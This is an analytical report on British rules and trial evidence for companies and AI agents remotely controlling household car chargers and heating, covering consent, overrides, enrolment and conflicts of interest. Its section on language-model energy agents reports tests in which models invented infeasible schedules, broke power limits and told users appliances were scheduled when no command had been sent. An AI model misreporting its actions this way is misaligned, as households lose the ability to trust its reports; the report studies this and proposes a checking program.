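
The consumer rules also lead companies to collect more data. To judge whether remote control of heating suits someone, Ofgem suggests asking about the building, health conditions, digital skills, ability to absorb a higher bill, and even "mindset, values, and social connections". One respondent warned DESNZ about inappropriate profiling. A company has to know which people have a medical need for warmth to protect them, but it could ask whether the home needs a steady temperature without asking for the diagnosis.

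### What consumer groups still want

Citizens Advice wants a Consumer Duty like the one in financial services, which would make companies responsible for helping customers get good results as well as for describing the product properly. If a driver on a managed tariff rarely plugged in long enough to save money, the company would have to notice and suggest something better, even if it had explained the tariff clearly. Ofgem's guidance encourages companies to do this but doesn't require it.

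The charity also opposes exempting electricity suppliers from conditions 11 to 14. It argues that if the supply licence already has similar rules, suppliers will find the new ones easy to meet. Ofgem says it has seen no evidence of harm so far, and relies on customers' right to end the supply contract and switch supplier. Switching is a roundabout remedy for a household that likes its supplier and only wants to stop it controlling the heat pump. Ofgem plans to set expectations for what suppliers tell customers about switching.

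Citizens Advice also wants households to have a statutory right to independent advice about these services, and a statutory body to represent their interests. At present, one contract can cover both electricity supply and control of the charger, and the official advice service might be able to help with only one of these. In *Consumer-led flexibility* (2026), DESNZ declined to set up a formal framework for engaging consumers, after receiving 62 responses with no clear consensus. It promised general information and a forum led by Ofgem, meeting perhaps twice a year from autumn 2026. General information won't help tenants work out whether to complain to the landlord, the manufacturer or the supplier when their heating keeps switching off.

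Changing provider is harder still. One respondent asked DESNZ for a defined process like the one for switching electricity supplier, in which the companies arrange the transfer between themselves, but DESNZ made no substantive change. Condition 13 stops a company from obstructing a switch that is already technically possible, but it gives customers no right to a switch that isn't. The owner of a charger that works only with its current provider's platform would therefore have to stay with that provider or have a charger that nobody manages.

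DESNZ plans to put its promised rules on compatible appliances to Parliament in 2027, and a common register of flexible appliances is due that September. Both should make a defined switching process easier to build. Until then, it is easier for a household to leave a company than to move its appliance to another company.

### Who consents for whom

The discussion so far has treated the household as one person. In Deer Park, the mother and children got hot, regardless of who had accepted the terms. The draft British licence has the same problem because it defines vulnerability by the customer's circumstances. A grandmother with a heart condition who lives with the customer is not clearly covered unless the company counts caring for her among those circumstances. Ofgem does encourage companies to consider the whole household, and a simple way to do so is to ask who else lives in the home.

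Consent is more complicated for tenants. A landlord may own the heat pump, the tenant may pay for the electricity, and a company may offer the landlord money to control the heating. The licence refers to the customer's appliance but doesn't make clear whose it is when one person owns it and another uses it. The landlord can reasonably agree to the installation of equipment. But the tenant has to live with the cold, so controlling the heating should require the tenant's agreement, and the tenant should receive the reward. If the landlord makes that agreement a condition of the tenancy, the tenant hasn't consented freely, particularly where flats are scarce.

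The override in the draft regulations helps here because it belongs to the end-user of the appliance, regardless of who signed the contract. Whether everyone in the home can use it depends on the design. New heating systems must have a digital interface on a separate device, such as a phone. If only the landlord or one housemate has the app, the others may not be able to turn the heating back on. A button on the wall that needs no password would solve this. Shared homes also need a way to remove people's access when they move out, so that a former partner can't keep adjusting the temperature.

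Ofgem tells companies to take reasonable steps to warn people who depend on heat of the risks and make sure the service is suitable before they sign up. Some homes will have to stay out of heating schemes altogether, but companies shouldn't refuse everyone with an illness. Someone who needs a warm bedroom may be happy to have a car charged at three in the morning, and shouldn't lose that saving because they are classed as vulnerable.

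For households that rely on medical equipment, the main concern is the home battery. Suppose someone uses an oxygen concentrator that draws 0.3 kW and wants 12 hours of backup for a power cut, which takes 3.6 kWh. With a 10 kWh battery, the household could let a company use the other 6.4 kWh and forbid it to drain the battery below 3.6 kWh. The limit has to be in the battery's own settings, where a mistake on the company's server can't override it.

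Sometimes the person affected can't consent. A daughter with power of attorney might sign for a father with dementia, but he may not recognise that the house is cold or know how to use an app. A narrow temperature range would protect him better than the option to override the agent, and excluding the heating from the agent's control would be safer still.

### When too many people override

Companies and grid operators object that if every household can cancel at any moment, nobody can count on the flexibility when the grid needs it most.

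Occasional overrides are not much of a problem because a company can allow for them. Suppose a company asks 5,000 cars to stop charging, each drawing 7.4 kW, for a total of 37 MW. If each driver independently has a 10% chance of overriding the request, about 4,500 cars stop and demand falls by about 33.3 MW. The number of overrides typically differs from the average of 500 by only about 21 cars, or 0.16 MW, so the company can sell 33 MW and usually deliver it.

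The company can fall short when many people override for the same reason at the same time. If a storm warning makes 40% of the drivers want a full battery, only 3,000 cars stop charging, demand falls by 22.2 MW, and the company is 10.8 MW short. Simultaneous overrides are more likely with heating and air conditioning, because the weather that strains the grid also makes people uncomfortable.

A company could limit overrides to, say, three a month. If it then blocks further overrides, a family with a sick child is locked out just as the Colorado customers were. The draft regulations appear to prohibit such lockouts for the appliances they cover. It is better to allow the fourth override and withhold part of the reward.

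Many schemes could do that from the first override. A driver who presses "bump charge" in the Octopus app loses the discount for the night but doesn't pay a fine. If the day rate equals the average capped rate, that costs the commuter about £2.97. Larger penalties would make the response more dependable, but people who can't afford them would be least able to override. A reasonable limit is that overriding should never leave a household worse off than if it had not joined.

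Some emergencies may still justify an exception. Xcel could have offered customers extra money to accept an emergency lock under a separate agreement, and let those who refused stay in the ordinary scheme. The agreement could state who declares an emergency, how long the lock can last and how hot the house may get, and exempt homes with a medical need. If half of the 22,000 households had accepted and each had cut its demand by 1 kW, Xcel could have relied on an 11 MW reduction from people who knew what they had agreed to.

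Britain's draft regulations make no such exception. They define outside control broadly enough to include a network operator's limit, so a British version of the German rules would conflict with the household's right to override. If DESNZ wanted to let local networks impose a limit that households could not refuse, it would have to remove part of that right.

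## Do households join, override and leave?

The rights to refuse, override and leave do little harm to the grid if most households join and rarely use them. Two large experiments with electric-car owners give very different impressions of whether that happens. In Britain, households that joined a managed-charging tariff cut their evening electricity use by 42% and seldom overrode the software. In California, fewer than one household in twenty accepted a similar offer, even for $40 a month.

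### Two offers by email

*AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) studied Intelligent Octopus Go, Octopus Energy's managed-charging tariff. Evison (2025) reports in *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills* that none of the participants had been on a smart tariff before.

In *Price Sensitivity and the Welfare Impacts of Managed Charging*, Simpson, Metcalfe and Schein (2024) describe a preregistered experiment in which they sorted 13,233 Octopus customers into blocks of about twelve similar households in the same region. In each block, two households got no email and seven got an email recommending the tariff. The other three got the email with an offer of £5 a month, £50 a month, or £50 a month if they didn't override the supplier's control. The payments lasted three months.

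*AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills* (Middleton, 2025) reports that 85% of the customers who switched were still on the tariff after 12 months. More than half never overrode the software. Household demand fell by 42% between 16:30 and 20:30 and rose by 50% between 23:30 and 05:30, while total consumption stayed the same.

Burlig and colleagues ran their experiment with Peninsula Clean Energy, a non-profit electricity retailer just south of San Francisco. They started with nearly every single-family household that the retailer knew had an electric car, rather than with volunteers. They excluded those with solar panels and randomly divided the remaining 12,174 into groups. An email invited 5,432 of these households to let an app manage their charging in return for $0, $5, $20 or $40 a month. Everyone who joined also entered a draw for $500.

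With no monthly payment, 1.0% of households joined. The share rose to just over 2% at $5, just over 4% at $20 and 4.6% at $40, which was about 15% of the average monthly bill. Across all the households that got the offer, the timing of electricity use hardly changed. The clearest effect was between midnight and 4 a.m., and even then the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 0.05 kWh an hour, compared with average use of about 0.93 kWh an hour.

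| | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the experiment | 13,233 | 12,174 |
| Monthly payment | £0, £5 or £50, for three months | $0, $5, $20 or $40 |
| Tariff beforehand | No smart tariff | Time-of-use tariff |
| Who has to act when the car plugs in | The driver, to stop the software | The driver, to let the software take over |
| Left the scheme | 15% within 12 months | Five households |
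| Main result | 42% less peak demand among those who joined | Almost no change among all who got an offer |

### Those who join and those who are asked

The last row of the table compares two different quantities. Suppose a supplier makes an offer to 1,000 similar households. Fifty join and each cuts its peak demand by 40%, while the other 950 change nothing. A researcher could correctly report a cut of 40% among the households that joined or 2% across all those that got the offer.

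Metcalfe and colleagues estimated the effect on joiners by doing this calculation backwards. They took the difference in average demand between the groups that got the email and the group that didn't, then divided it by the extra share of households that joined. In the invented example, 2% divided by 0.05 gives 40%. This method avoids comparing joiners with people who chose not to join, who may differ from them in other ways. The researchers also tried a non-randomised comparison, which gave a meaningfully different answer because it covered a different sample of customers.

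The method assumes that the email affects electricity use only by persuading people to join. If some drivers read about the savings and set a timer on their old tariff instead, the method wrongly counts their change as an effect of the new tariff. The method also magnifies errors because it divides by a small share. If the 2% is accurate only to within half a percentage point, the effect on joiners could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

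Enrolment was fairly similar in the two experiments. Middleton reports that a simple email raised adoption of the British tariff "by 3.4%", which probably means 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 42% cut gives a fall of about 1.4% in peak demand across everyone who got the email. Burlig and colleagues note that the British experiment found similarly low enrolment.

An aggregator that wants to know what its existing customers can deliver needs to know the effect on households that join. For its 2030 target, the British government needs to know the effect on all households, whether or not they join, because a large effect on those that join won't meet the target if too few do.

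### Why the Californian joiners changed so little

Low enrolment is only part of the explanation, because even the Californians who joined shifted little of their demand, partly because they had less left to shift. All the households in the experiment already paid less for electricity outside peak hours, and those that joined were already using more than their neighbours between midnight and 4 a.m. The app did keep the charging sessions it managed from adding to household use between 4 and 9 p.m., but few of these drivers had been charging in the evening anyway.

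They also used the app only sporadically. About 20% of those who joined never let it manage a session but still collected their monthly payment.

The British households started on a much less favourable tariff, with no cheap hours. Their new tariff charged 7.5p per kWh for the whole house between 23:30 and 05:30, and about 30p at other times. The 42% therefore reflects the combined effect of automated charging and a cheap night rate. Some drivers would have charged at night for 7.5p using only a timer. No group in the registered design got the cheap night rate without the supplier's control, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the automation from that of the price. Metcalfe and colleagues think the managed tariff was probably more efficient than real-time prices without AI, but they base this on the low number of overrides and a theoretical model.

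That leaves some room for the price-led approach, but it did no better in California. Burlig and colleagues offered other households a steeper time-of-use tariff, under which electricity cost 5 cents more at peak times and 5 cents less off-peak. About 3% accepted it for the whole house and 4% for the car alone, rates as low as those for remote control. The tariff had no detectable effect on consumption.

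The British researchers were affiliated with Octopus Energy, which sells the tariff and benefits from evidence that customers like it. All three investigators on the registration listed their affiliation as Centre for Net Zero, Octopus Energy Group. J-PAL's *EV-Flex* describes the centre as a research unit founded by Octopus Energy.

Random assignment and smart-meter data limit how far that interest could have distorted the 42% figure. The registered period of interest was 16:00 to 20:00 and the published figure covers 16:30 to 20:30, but the half-hour shift is unlikely to explain much of so large a fall. The override figures are more open to interpretation because they don't show why people left the software alone.

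### What one email can establish

Of the Californian drivers who were emailed an offer of managed charging, 95% didn't enrol, many of them probably because they never opened the email. Doubling the payment from $20 to $40 raised enrolment by only about half a percentage point, which is hard to explain if most drivers had read the offer and considered it.

Some of those who did read it seem to have objected to giving up control. The retailer offered a separate group only monitoring of the car's charging, and 49 households accepted. When it offered managed charging without payment to a group of similar size, 21 accepted. When it offered to pay $5 a month for managed charging, the gap disappeared. A small payment was therefore enough to overcome the reluctance, although these numbers are small.

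A single email persuaded a few per cent of households to join the trial, but British experience elsewhere suggests that more would join if they had more chances. Middleton cites an estimate that a quarter of British electric-car owners use smart charging, and LCP Delta found that the number of households on special offers for electric cars doubled between 2024 and 2025. These drivers had many chances to join, such as when they bought the car, had the charger fitted or changed supplier.

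*Utility-Managed EV Charging Can Lower Electric Rates* (2026), by ACEEE, an American group that campaigns for energy efficiency, argues that utilities can raise enrolment with clearer messages, better incentives, smoother apps and more outreach. That is plausible, though the Californian offer already had several advantages. A well-regarded retailer offered it to early adopters of electric cars near Silicon Valley, and drivers could decline control every time they plugged in.

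Burlig and colleagues also calculated whether 4.6% enrolment would be enough to prevent overloads on 173 local power lines, assuming that the software worked perfectly. If 5% of households added a charger, it would be enough on 56% of the lines, presumably including many that had enough spare capacity without any control. If 25% added one, it would be enough on only 9%. A network company that relied on volunteers would need to recruit far more of them than one email did.

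### Cars that were already enrolled

The CrowdFlex trials tested how much flexibility a company can get from drivers who already let software schedule their charging. The last trial ran from July to September 2025 with customers of the supplier OVO and the charger company Ohme. NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) lists 33,060 participants at the end and 60 events, including 40 in which the grid operator wanted cars to use more electricity. It wanted them to use less in the other 20.

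The trial had two control groups. In one, the company's software did not respond to the events. In the other, it responded automatically, but the drivers got no extra payment or message. The remaining customers had signed up to be rewarded for plugging in more often. The basic reward was £1 a week for three sessions, £2 for four, and £3 for five or more. The table shows average demand per customer during the events.

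| | Software ignored the event | Software followed the event | Followed it, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVO, more demand wanted | 0.412 kW | 0.569 kW | 0.695–0.709 kW |
| OVO, less demand wanted | 0.158 kW | 0.121 kW | 0.114–0.123 kW |
| Ohme, more demand wanted | 0.432 kW | 0.476 kW | 0.613–0.649 kW |
| Ohme, less demand wanted | 0.164 kW | 0.085 kW | 0.075–0.097 kW |

Automatic control both raised and lowered demand, but the amounts were small. When the grid needed less demand, each OVO customer cut theirs by an average of 0.037 kW. At that rate, a 1 MW reduction would take about 27,000 customers, even though 135 chargers at full power draw that much. At any moment most cars are away, full or waiting for a cheaper hour, and OVO's software had already moved most charging out of the expensive evening hours. That shift is valuable too, but the company can't sell it again as an emergency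 reduction.

The rewards got people to plug in 23–25% more often at OVO and 32–37% more often at Ohme. This helped when the grid had electricity to spare, because more cars were available to charge, but it made no detectable difference when the grid was short. Ohme also tested a larger reward, up to £4 a week, which did no better than the basic one. Its customers on rewards used about 14–15% more electricity charging at home. Some of that probably replaced charging elsewhere, but paying people to plug in may also increase demand for electricity.

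The comparison between rewarded and unrewarded customers is weaker than the one between the two control groups, because only the rewarded customers had volunteered for the trial. Even within OVO's managed-charging scheme, volunteers had kept their cars plugged in for about 48 hours a week before the trial, compared with 38 hours for the customers from whom OVO drew its controls. OVO therefore chose controls who resembled the volunteers. Ohme did the same, but later found mismatches and had to cut each control group from 2,500 customers to just over 1,000.

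In the previous winter's trial, OVO customers on the rising reward used 39% less electricity than the control group when the grid needed a reduction, according to NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2025). The trial had no control group whose software followed the events, so it could not separate the effect of rewards from that of automatic control. Given the summer results, automatic control seems likely to account for most of the difference.

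A separate part of CrowdFlex asked 107,000 OVO customers to shift their household electricity use. NESO's *CrowdFlex innovation project announces final domestic flexibility trial results* reports that 80% of those surveyed did so manually and that automation helped people shift 30% more on average. People with more electricity use to shift may be more likely to automate it, so automation may not have caused the whole difference.

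### The fault that looked like a wave of opt-outs

At OVO, 22% of the customers on rewards dropped out in under three months, compared with 8% at Ohme. OVO's control groups, who hadn't signed up for the trial, lost 19%, so dissatisfaction with the rewards or messages probably explains little of OVO's dropout rate. Most of those who dropped out had left OVO or given up its managed-charging add-on. NESO suggests that changing electricity supplier is easier than changing charger company, which would explain Ohme's lower rate.

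Having their cars controlled during events doesn't seem to have made people leave either. Among OVO's controls, 18% of those whose cars followed the events dropped out, compared with 21% of those whose cars ignored them. But OVO sent neither group messages about the events, so many drivers may not have known they were happening.

In late August, the trial team noticed an unusual number of opt-outs at OVO. A technical fault had temporarily removed the managed-charging add-on from some accounts, which made those customers ineligible for the rest of the trial. The fault wrongly dropped 725 customers from the reward groups. They could not earn rewards in September, and their cars stopped responding to events.

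The 725 customers removed by the fault appear to be included in the drop-out figures. If so, they make up about 40% of the departures from the rewarded groups, and without them the drop-out rate would be about 13% instead of 22%. The researchers found that these customers charged much like everyone else, so the fault probably did little damage to the estimates of demand, but it made the opt-out count a poor measure of what customers wanted. Companies that report exit rates to a regulator should have to count customers who chose to leave separately from those a system removed.

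### Thermostats and heat pumps

Heating and cooling are harder to automate than car charging, because people feel the result. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, installed smart thermostats in randomly chosen American homes and followed energy use for 18 months. Engineers had predicted substantial savings, but the researchers found no significant effect. Thermostat records suggested that this was because residents kept changing the efficient settings. The experiment tested energy saving in general, not a company adjusting the temperature when the grid is strained, but it shows that automation can work as designed and still save little energy once people live with it.

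The size of the change also matters. *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (Brown, Johnstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that lowered the default winter temperature on an office building's thermostats and recorded what the occupants did over six weeks. On average, each 1°C reduction in the default lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C. A 1°C reduction worked better than a 2°C reduction, after which people were more likely to turn the heating back up. Office workers don't pay for the heating, so households might tolerate larger reductions. Even so, a scheme could achieve more with several small adjustments than with a single large one that many people override.

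Heat-pump trials have generally been much smaller than those with cars, partly because fewer households have heat pumps. Override rates from car charging would be a misleading guide to heating, as would an annual average, because households are likely to override heating mostly on the coldest evenings.

### Asked to join, or enrolled unless they refuse

The best-known evidence on default enrolment in electricity comes from an experiment in Sacramento, California, which Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Default effects and follow-on behaviour*. The city's utility randomly divided households into groups, inviting some to join a new tariff and enrolling others unless they refused. One version had a higher price on weekday afternoons and early evenings, and another had a much higher price on about a dozen very hot days each summer.

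About 20% of households joined when the utility asked them to. When it enrolled them by default, more than 90% stayed. The households that had actively joined cut their peak demand by more per household, but default enrollment produced a larger total reduction because it covered many more homes.

In a hypothetical group of 100 households, if 20 join and each cuts its peak demand by 20%, the average cut across the group is 4%. If the utility instead enrols everyone, 90 stay, and those 90 cut their demand by an average of 10%, the average cut across the group is 9%. The 90 include the 20 that would have joined anyway, so the other 70 must have cut their demand by about 7% on average, roughly a third as much as the 20.

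In the Sacramento experiment, the utility changed the price of electricity, and each household still decided when to run its air conditioner. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the British government's idea of putting households that receive publicly funded equipment on a flexible tariff by default. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a company started adjusting people's heating by default.

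Default enrolment in managed charging is also difficult in practice. Burlig and colleagues point out that a utility often doesn't know who has an electric car, and that the driver has to grant access to the car. They suggest that compulsory registration of powerful home chargers would make automatic enrolment possible.

### Does staying in count as consent?

Because the Sacramento utility assigned households at random, the groups were alike to begin with. About 20 in every 100 households would take the new tariff whether they had to opt in or opt out, and fewer than ten would avoid it in both cases. The remaining 70 or so would stay on whichever tariff was the default. Their staying on the new tariff isn't good evidence that they agreed to it, because similar households stayed off it when that was the default. For the same reason, households that didn't join when asked, and the Californian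 drivers who ignored the offer of managed charging, hadn't necessarily refused.

Supporters of default enrolment can reply that some tariff has to be the default, and that a flat one, with its subsidy for evening use, isn't neutral either. The Sacramento households were also free to leave, and those that would not have joined on their own still changed their consumption, so at least some had noticed the new prices. Default enrolment in a tariff seems acceptable if a household gets clear notice, can leave without charge and doesn't lose much money before it finds out. It is still better to call it a default with a right to leave than to say that 90% of households consented.

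Remote control differs from a new tariff because it acts inside the home without the household doing anything. A family put on a tariff by default can ignore the price, keep the house cool and pay a higher bill. If a company controls the thermostat by default, the family might learn about the scheme only when it wakes up in a hot house, as happened in Deer Park, so its earlier silence can't count as informed consent.

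A third option, besides opt-in and default enrolment, is to require a choice when an installer fits a charger or heat pump. During set-up, the household would say whether a company may control the device, with neither answer preselected. This would make the household consider the question briefly, which an email can't ensure, without presuming its answer. Enrolment would probably fall between the two Sacramento figures if people saw a worthwhile reward, though that experiment didn't test such a choice.

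### What a low override rate means

Middleton reports that the British tariff's software optimised 97.7% of electricity consumption. If this refers to car charging, as it presumably does, drivers overrode the software for only 2.3% of the energy, equivalent to four or five full charges a year for a household that charges 200 times. Nearly half of households could still have overridden it at least once, and they may have done so on the nights when it mattered most to them.

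The simplest explanation is that people were content and had no reason to override, because their cars were ready on time and the electricity was cheap. In support of this, 85% stayed for a year even though their payments stopped after three months. Metcalfe and colleagues also found similar override behaviour in Britain, the United States, Germany and Spain, so it isn't peculiar to British drivers.

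Inattention would produce similar numbers. In California, a fifth of those who joined never used managed charging, but only five households left the scheme. The drivers who never used it had no reason to leave, because they were paid anyway. The British software controlled charging unless the driver stopped it, while the Californian app needed the driver's permission for each session. Drivers who simply left the settings alone could therefore look enthusiastic in Britain and reluctant in California.

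Some people may not override because they don't know they can, or don't realise the software has done anything. Others know but don't want to lose money. One of the British groups received £50 a month on condition that it didn't override, so an average that includes this group partly reflects that payment.

Drivers can also get round the software without pressing the override button. Someone who doesn't trust it to finish by seven can enter six o'clock, or ask for a 90% charge when 60% would do. The company would record no override, but it would have less flexibility over when to charge the car. And the people who would have overridden most often may never have joined, or may be among the 15% who left.

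Companies could easily find out which explanation is right. A supplier could remind a randomly chosen half of its customers that they may override, explain how and what it costs, and then compare how often each half overrides. If the reminder made no difference and a survey showed that most people already knew about the override button, contentment would be the likely explanation. If overrides doubled, the earlier figure partly reflected customers not knowing they could override. With heat pumps, the supplier should run the test on the coldest evenings, when people who know about the button have the most reason to press it.

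## Does the agent serve the household?

Low override rates suggest that most households rarely check what their agent does overnight. The agent can make mistakes, such as leaving the car half charged. It can also work without error but serve someone else's interests over the household's, for example by charging the car at the hour that earns its supplier the most. Better software should reduce mistakes, but it won't remove a conflict of interest.

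### Ordinary days and awkward ones

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models work as household energy agents. They asked five models to schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger as cheaply as possible on a tariff whose price changes every half hour. The tests used 12 days of real British prices from spring 2026 and included more than 1,100 runs. For comparison, an ordinary optimisation program calculated the cheapest possible schedule in less than a second.

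Without conflicting demands, the models came close to that minimum. Four of the five scheduled every appliance in every run, and the fifth managed 97%. The median schedule cost at most 0.01% more than the cheapest. Expensive mistakes happened mostly on days when prices swung widely or fell below zero, and the worst schedule cost 123% more than necessary.

Over a simulated week, three of the language models cut the electricity bill to about £25, compared with £51 for a timer set to midnight. A conventional optimiser that looked only at prices did just as well, at £24.62, so the language models' advantage is that people can tell them what they want in ordinary words. Most homes would save less than this, because the simulated car takes 44 kWh per session, about three times what our commuter needs.

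The models did much worse in 13 scenarios that Jonah and colleagues wrote to test conflicting requirements. In some, the driver had to leave before the cheapest hours ended. In others, the home had a limit on its total power, or no schedule could meet the request.

| Model | Found the cheapest schedule, no conflict | Complied when requirements conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 92% |
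| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 50% |

A low bill is a poor test of an agent, as GPT-4o-mini's results show. One pair of scenarios limited the appliances to 9 kW in total, so the 7.4 kW charger couldn't run at the same time as the 2 kW washing machine or the 1.8 kW dishwasher. GPT-4o-mini broke the limit every time. A schedule that ignores a limit can be cheaper than any schedule that respects it, so a household that looked only at its bill would have thought the agent was doing well.

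### Mistakes that look like success

In two scenarios the car could not finish charging before the driver left, and the right answer was to tell the driver. Qwen invented a schedule in seven of its 12 runs and Llama in six, while Claude and Gemini never did. A driver given an invented schedule doesn't find out until morning that the car isn't ready, whereas a warning at ten the evening before would have let them plan to stop at a rapid charger.

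Some models also confirmed actions they had not taken. This happened when they had to write their commands as ordinary text for another program to interpret, instead of filling in a fixed format. Claude completed only half of its runs with text commands. In 89% of its failed runs with a single appliance, it sent no command but told the user that the appliance was scheduled.

The oddest mistake came in a scenario with a 06:30 deadline and no time to spare. Claude and Gemini both started the charge half an hour too late, which on a 7.4 kW charger leaves the car 3.7 kWh short, or about 12 miles. Both had explained the deadline correctly, so nobody reading their explanations would have noticed the mistake.

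Reminding the models that firm limits come before cost helped in some cases. Gemini got much better at handling conflicting instructions, but Llama got worse. When the first attempt to fetch prices failed, Llama recovered in every run without the reminder but in only a third of runs with it.

These tests used archived prices and simulated requests, with no real household or appliance. Much stronger models now exist and may well make fewer of these mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to an agent installed today. A household can't tell from an agent's explanation whether the agent acted correctly, and that finding is likely to hold for longer than the percentages.

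A model's results also depend heavily on the system around it. El Makroum and colleagues had earlier tested three models on Austrian prices, with a separate specialist agent for each appliance. Llama matched the cheapest schedule in every scenario. Qwen and a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, scheduled single appliances perfectly but struggled to coordinate all three appliances. In the British tests, Qwen scheduled all three every time once it could send commands in a fixed format, and Llama came last when requirements conflicted. A regulator that wanted to certify such agents would therefore have to test the complete product and retest it after major updates.

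### A fixed program that checks the schedule

As a remedy, Jonah and colleagues propose a simple, fixed program that checks every schedule before an appliance acts on it. The program reads only the commands, not the model's explanation. It checks that each requested appliance appears exactly once, runs for long enough and finishes on time, and that the appliances together stay under the power limit.

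If a six-hour charge has to end by 06:30 and the model starts it at 01:00, the program calculates that it will end at 07:00 and rejects the schedule. If the model has told the user that the car is scheduled but has sent no command, the program finds the car missing from the list. It can then prompt the model again or pass the job to a conventional optimiser.

This would catch the broken power limits, missed deadlines and missing commands, though Jonah and colleagues leave testing the complete arrangement to later work. It would not catch a schedule that meets every requirement but costs far more than necessary, because the program doesn't check the price. It would also miss a requirement that the model recorded incorrectly. If the model misreads the calendar and records the deadline as 08:30, a schedule that ends at 08:00 passes the check and the driver still leaves with too little charge.

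Handing all the scheduling to an optimiser doesn't solve this problem either. El Makroum and colleagues describe an earlier system in which the language model only turned a conversation into settings for an optimiser, and 88% of those settings were right. The household still has to confirm the important ones. A short message from the agent, such as "Car ready by 06:30, at least 15 kWh", would be enough, and the agent would need to send it again only when something changed.

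### Which instruction should win

In one scenario, the user asked for the car to charge overnight, but the calendar showed a 05:30 departure, before the car would be ready. Jonah and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it followed the calendar rather than the user's request. Claude did so every time, while GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the user and scored zero.

Whether obeying the user was a mistake is debatable. The driver may have forgotten the early start and would welcome the correction. But the trip may also have been cancelled, or the entry may belong to someone who is taking the train. A 9 kW limit applies whatever anyone wants, while a calendar entry is only evidence of what the household needs. An agent that treats both as firm limits lets an old calendar entry override what a person has just asked for.

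The agent should ask the driver whether the trip is still on. If nobody answers, it should risk the mistake that does less harm. If early charging costs 10p more per kilowatt-hour, getting our commuter's car ready for a trip that isn't happening wastes £1.50, while an uncharged car at 05:30 could cost a day's pay. If the driver confirms that the trip is off, the agent should accept that answer, even if its software still rates the calendar as more reliable.

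Whoever writes the agent's instructions currently decides these priorities, and the household may never see them. The household should be able to see the order of priorities and change most of it. It shouldn't be able to remove limits that protect the wiring or the local network, and one person with the app shouldn't be able to override another resident's need for heat.

### The same bill, a different profit

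A schedule checker can't detect whether an agent is also serving a company's interests, because many schedules will usually have the car ready on time, and the company can pick the one that pays it best.

Octopus Energy schedules charging for the cheapest half hours in the wholesale market, while the driver pays a fixed rate. Evison reports that the tariff also takes account of ancillary markets, in which the grid operator, NESO, buys services that keep the system stable. The company can also earn money through the Balancing Mechanism, in which NESO pays for changes in supply or demand at short notice. NESO's *Trial of Small Aggregated Assets BMU in the Balancing Mechanism* found that homes on the tariff could both raise and lower their demand between 17:00 and 07:00. These changes helped balance the grid more when they were made to a schedule already based on wholesale prices. A company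 can therefore earn from the same car twice in one night, by buying cheap power and then by moving the charging session when NESO asks.

The table shows two ways to give the commuter's car its 15 kWh by 07:00. The 6.5p rate is Octopus's lowest, and the other prices are invented.

| | Start at 00:00 | Start at 04:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Car finishes charging | 02:02 | 06:32 |
| Household pays, at 6.5p per kWh | 97.5p | 97.5p |
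| Wholesale price per kWh | 5p | 2p |
| Company pays for the power | 75p | 30p |
| Payment from NESO | None | 20p |
| Left for the company | 22.5p | 87.5p |

The company makes 65p more from the later schedule, before network charges and other costs, which would come to £130 over 200 nights a year. The driver's bill is the same, but the driver has only 28 minutes to spare instead of almost five hours. If the charger loses its connection at 04:30, or someone needs the car at 05:00, the household bears the consequences.

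The profit alone doesn't prove that the company is disloyal. The company will lose money on nights when the wholesale price is above 6.5p, and its expected earnings help to pay for the low rate. If the household had its own agent on a half-hourly tariff, that agent might also choose 04:30. The household would then keep the 45p saving on wholesale power, but it would also pay more on expensive nights. The profit is a problem when the company earns it by imposing a risk or inconvenience that the household hasn't accepted.

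Companies can also try to get customers to accept more inconvenience. In the CrowdFlex trials, messages and payments persuaded drivers to change their deadlines for having the car ready, according to NESO's *Ofgem Strategic Innovation Fund CrowdFlex Closure Report* (2026). The change did not significantly improve the response to events, possibly because it was too small. It is fair for a company to offer people money for a later deadline, but unfair to have its app fill in a later time by default without telling them who benefits.

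### A duty of loyalty

Under the British licence, a company that controls appliances will have to treat customers fairly and recommend suitable services, but it won't have to tell them what it earns from controlling their car. DESNZ's planned exemption for companies that act only for the consumer comes closer to a test of loyalty, but it depends on whether the company sells services to network operators or energy traders, not on whether its schedules benefit the household.

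A duty of loyalty would require the company to put the household's interests first when making decisions on its behalf, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. The strictest version would make the company give the household all its trading profits, but then the company would have little reason to offer a fixed price and bear the losses on nights when trading goes badly.

A narrower duty would be more practical. The company could choose the most profitable schedule within the household's limits, but it could not make the household worse off for its own gain unless the household agreed and was paid. The driver might ask for charging to finish by six, an hour before the deadline, or accept a smaller margin in return for a lower rate. Ofgem could check compliance from records that companies probably already have, such as how close to the deadline cars finish charging and how often they miss it.

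It would also help if the company told each household once a year how much of the household's electricity use it had shifted to other times, how much the household had saved, and how much the company had earned per customer on average from the shifting. A supplier that trades on behalf of thousands of cars can't easily work out what one of them earned, but it can calculate an average.

Companies could object that shops don't disclose their profit on a loaf of bread, and that customers only need to compare prices. This argument is reasonable as long as dissatisfied customers can easily go elsewhere.

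### Exit fees and tied devices

LCP Delta found that British households get better rates when they combine a tariff with letting the supplier manage a device, and that suppliers increasingly design tariffs for particular technologies and brands. The charger a household chooses can therefore determine which offers it can take up later.

Suppliers can also tie customers in by selling a device cheaply alongside a long contract. How easily the customer can leave then depends on the exit fee. The British licence will cap this fee at the company's "direct economic loss", including where the customer has leased the appliance or bought it on credit. One company told DESNZ that the cap could prevent businesses from recovering the real cost of such bundles. Another respondent asked what "direct economic loss" means. DESNZ made no substantive change.

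The size of the exit fee could depend heavily on how "loss" is defined. If the loss is only the unpaid part of the charger, the fee falls to nothing as the customer pays it off. If the company could also count lost trading profit, the fee might be much larger. A company that made 87.5p a night from the commuter's car, as in the later schedule, would earn £175 a year over 200 nights, so it might claim £350 in lost profit from a customer who left two years early. Ofgem should make clear that such profits don't count, because otherwise the customers whose flexibility is worth the most would pay the most to leave.

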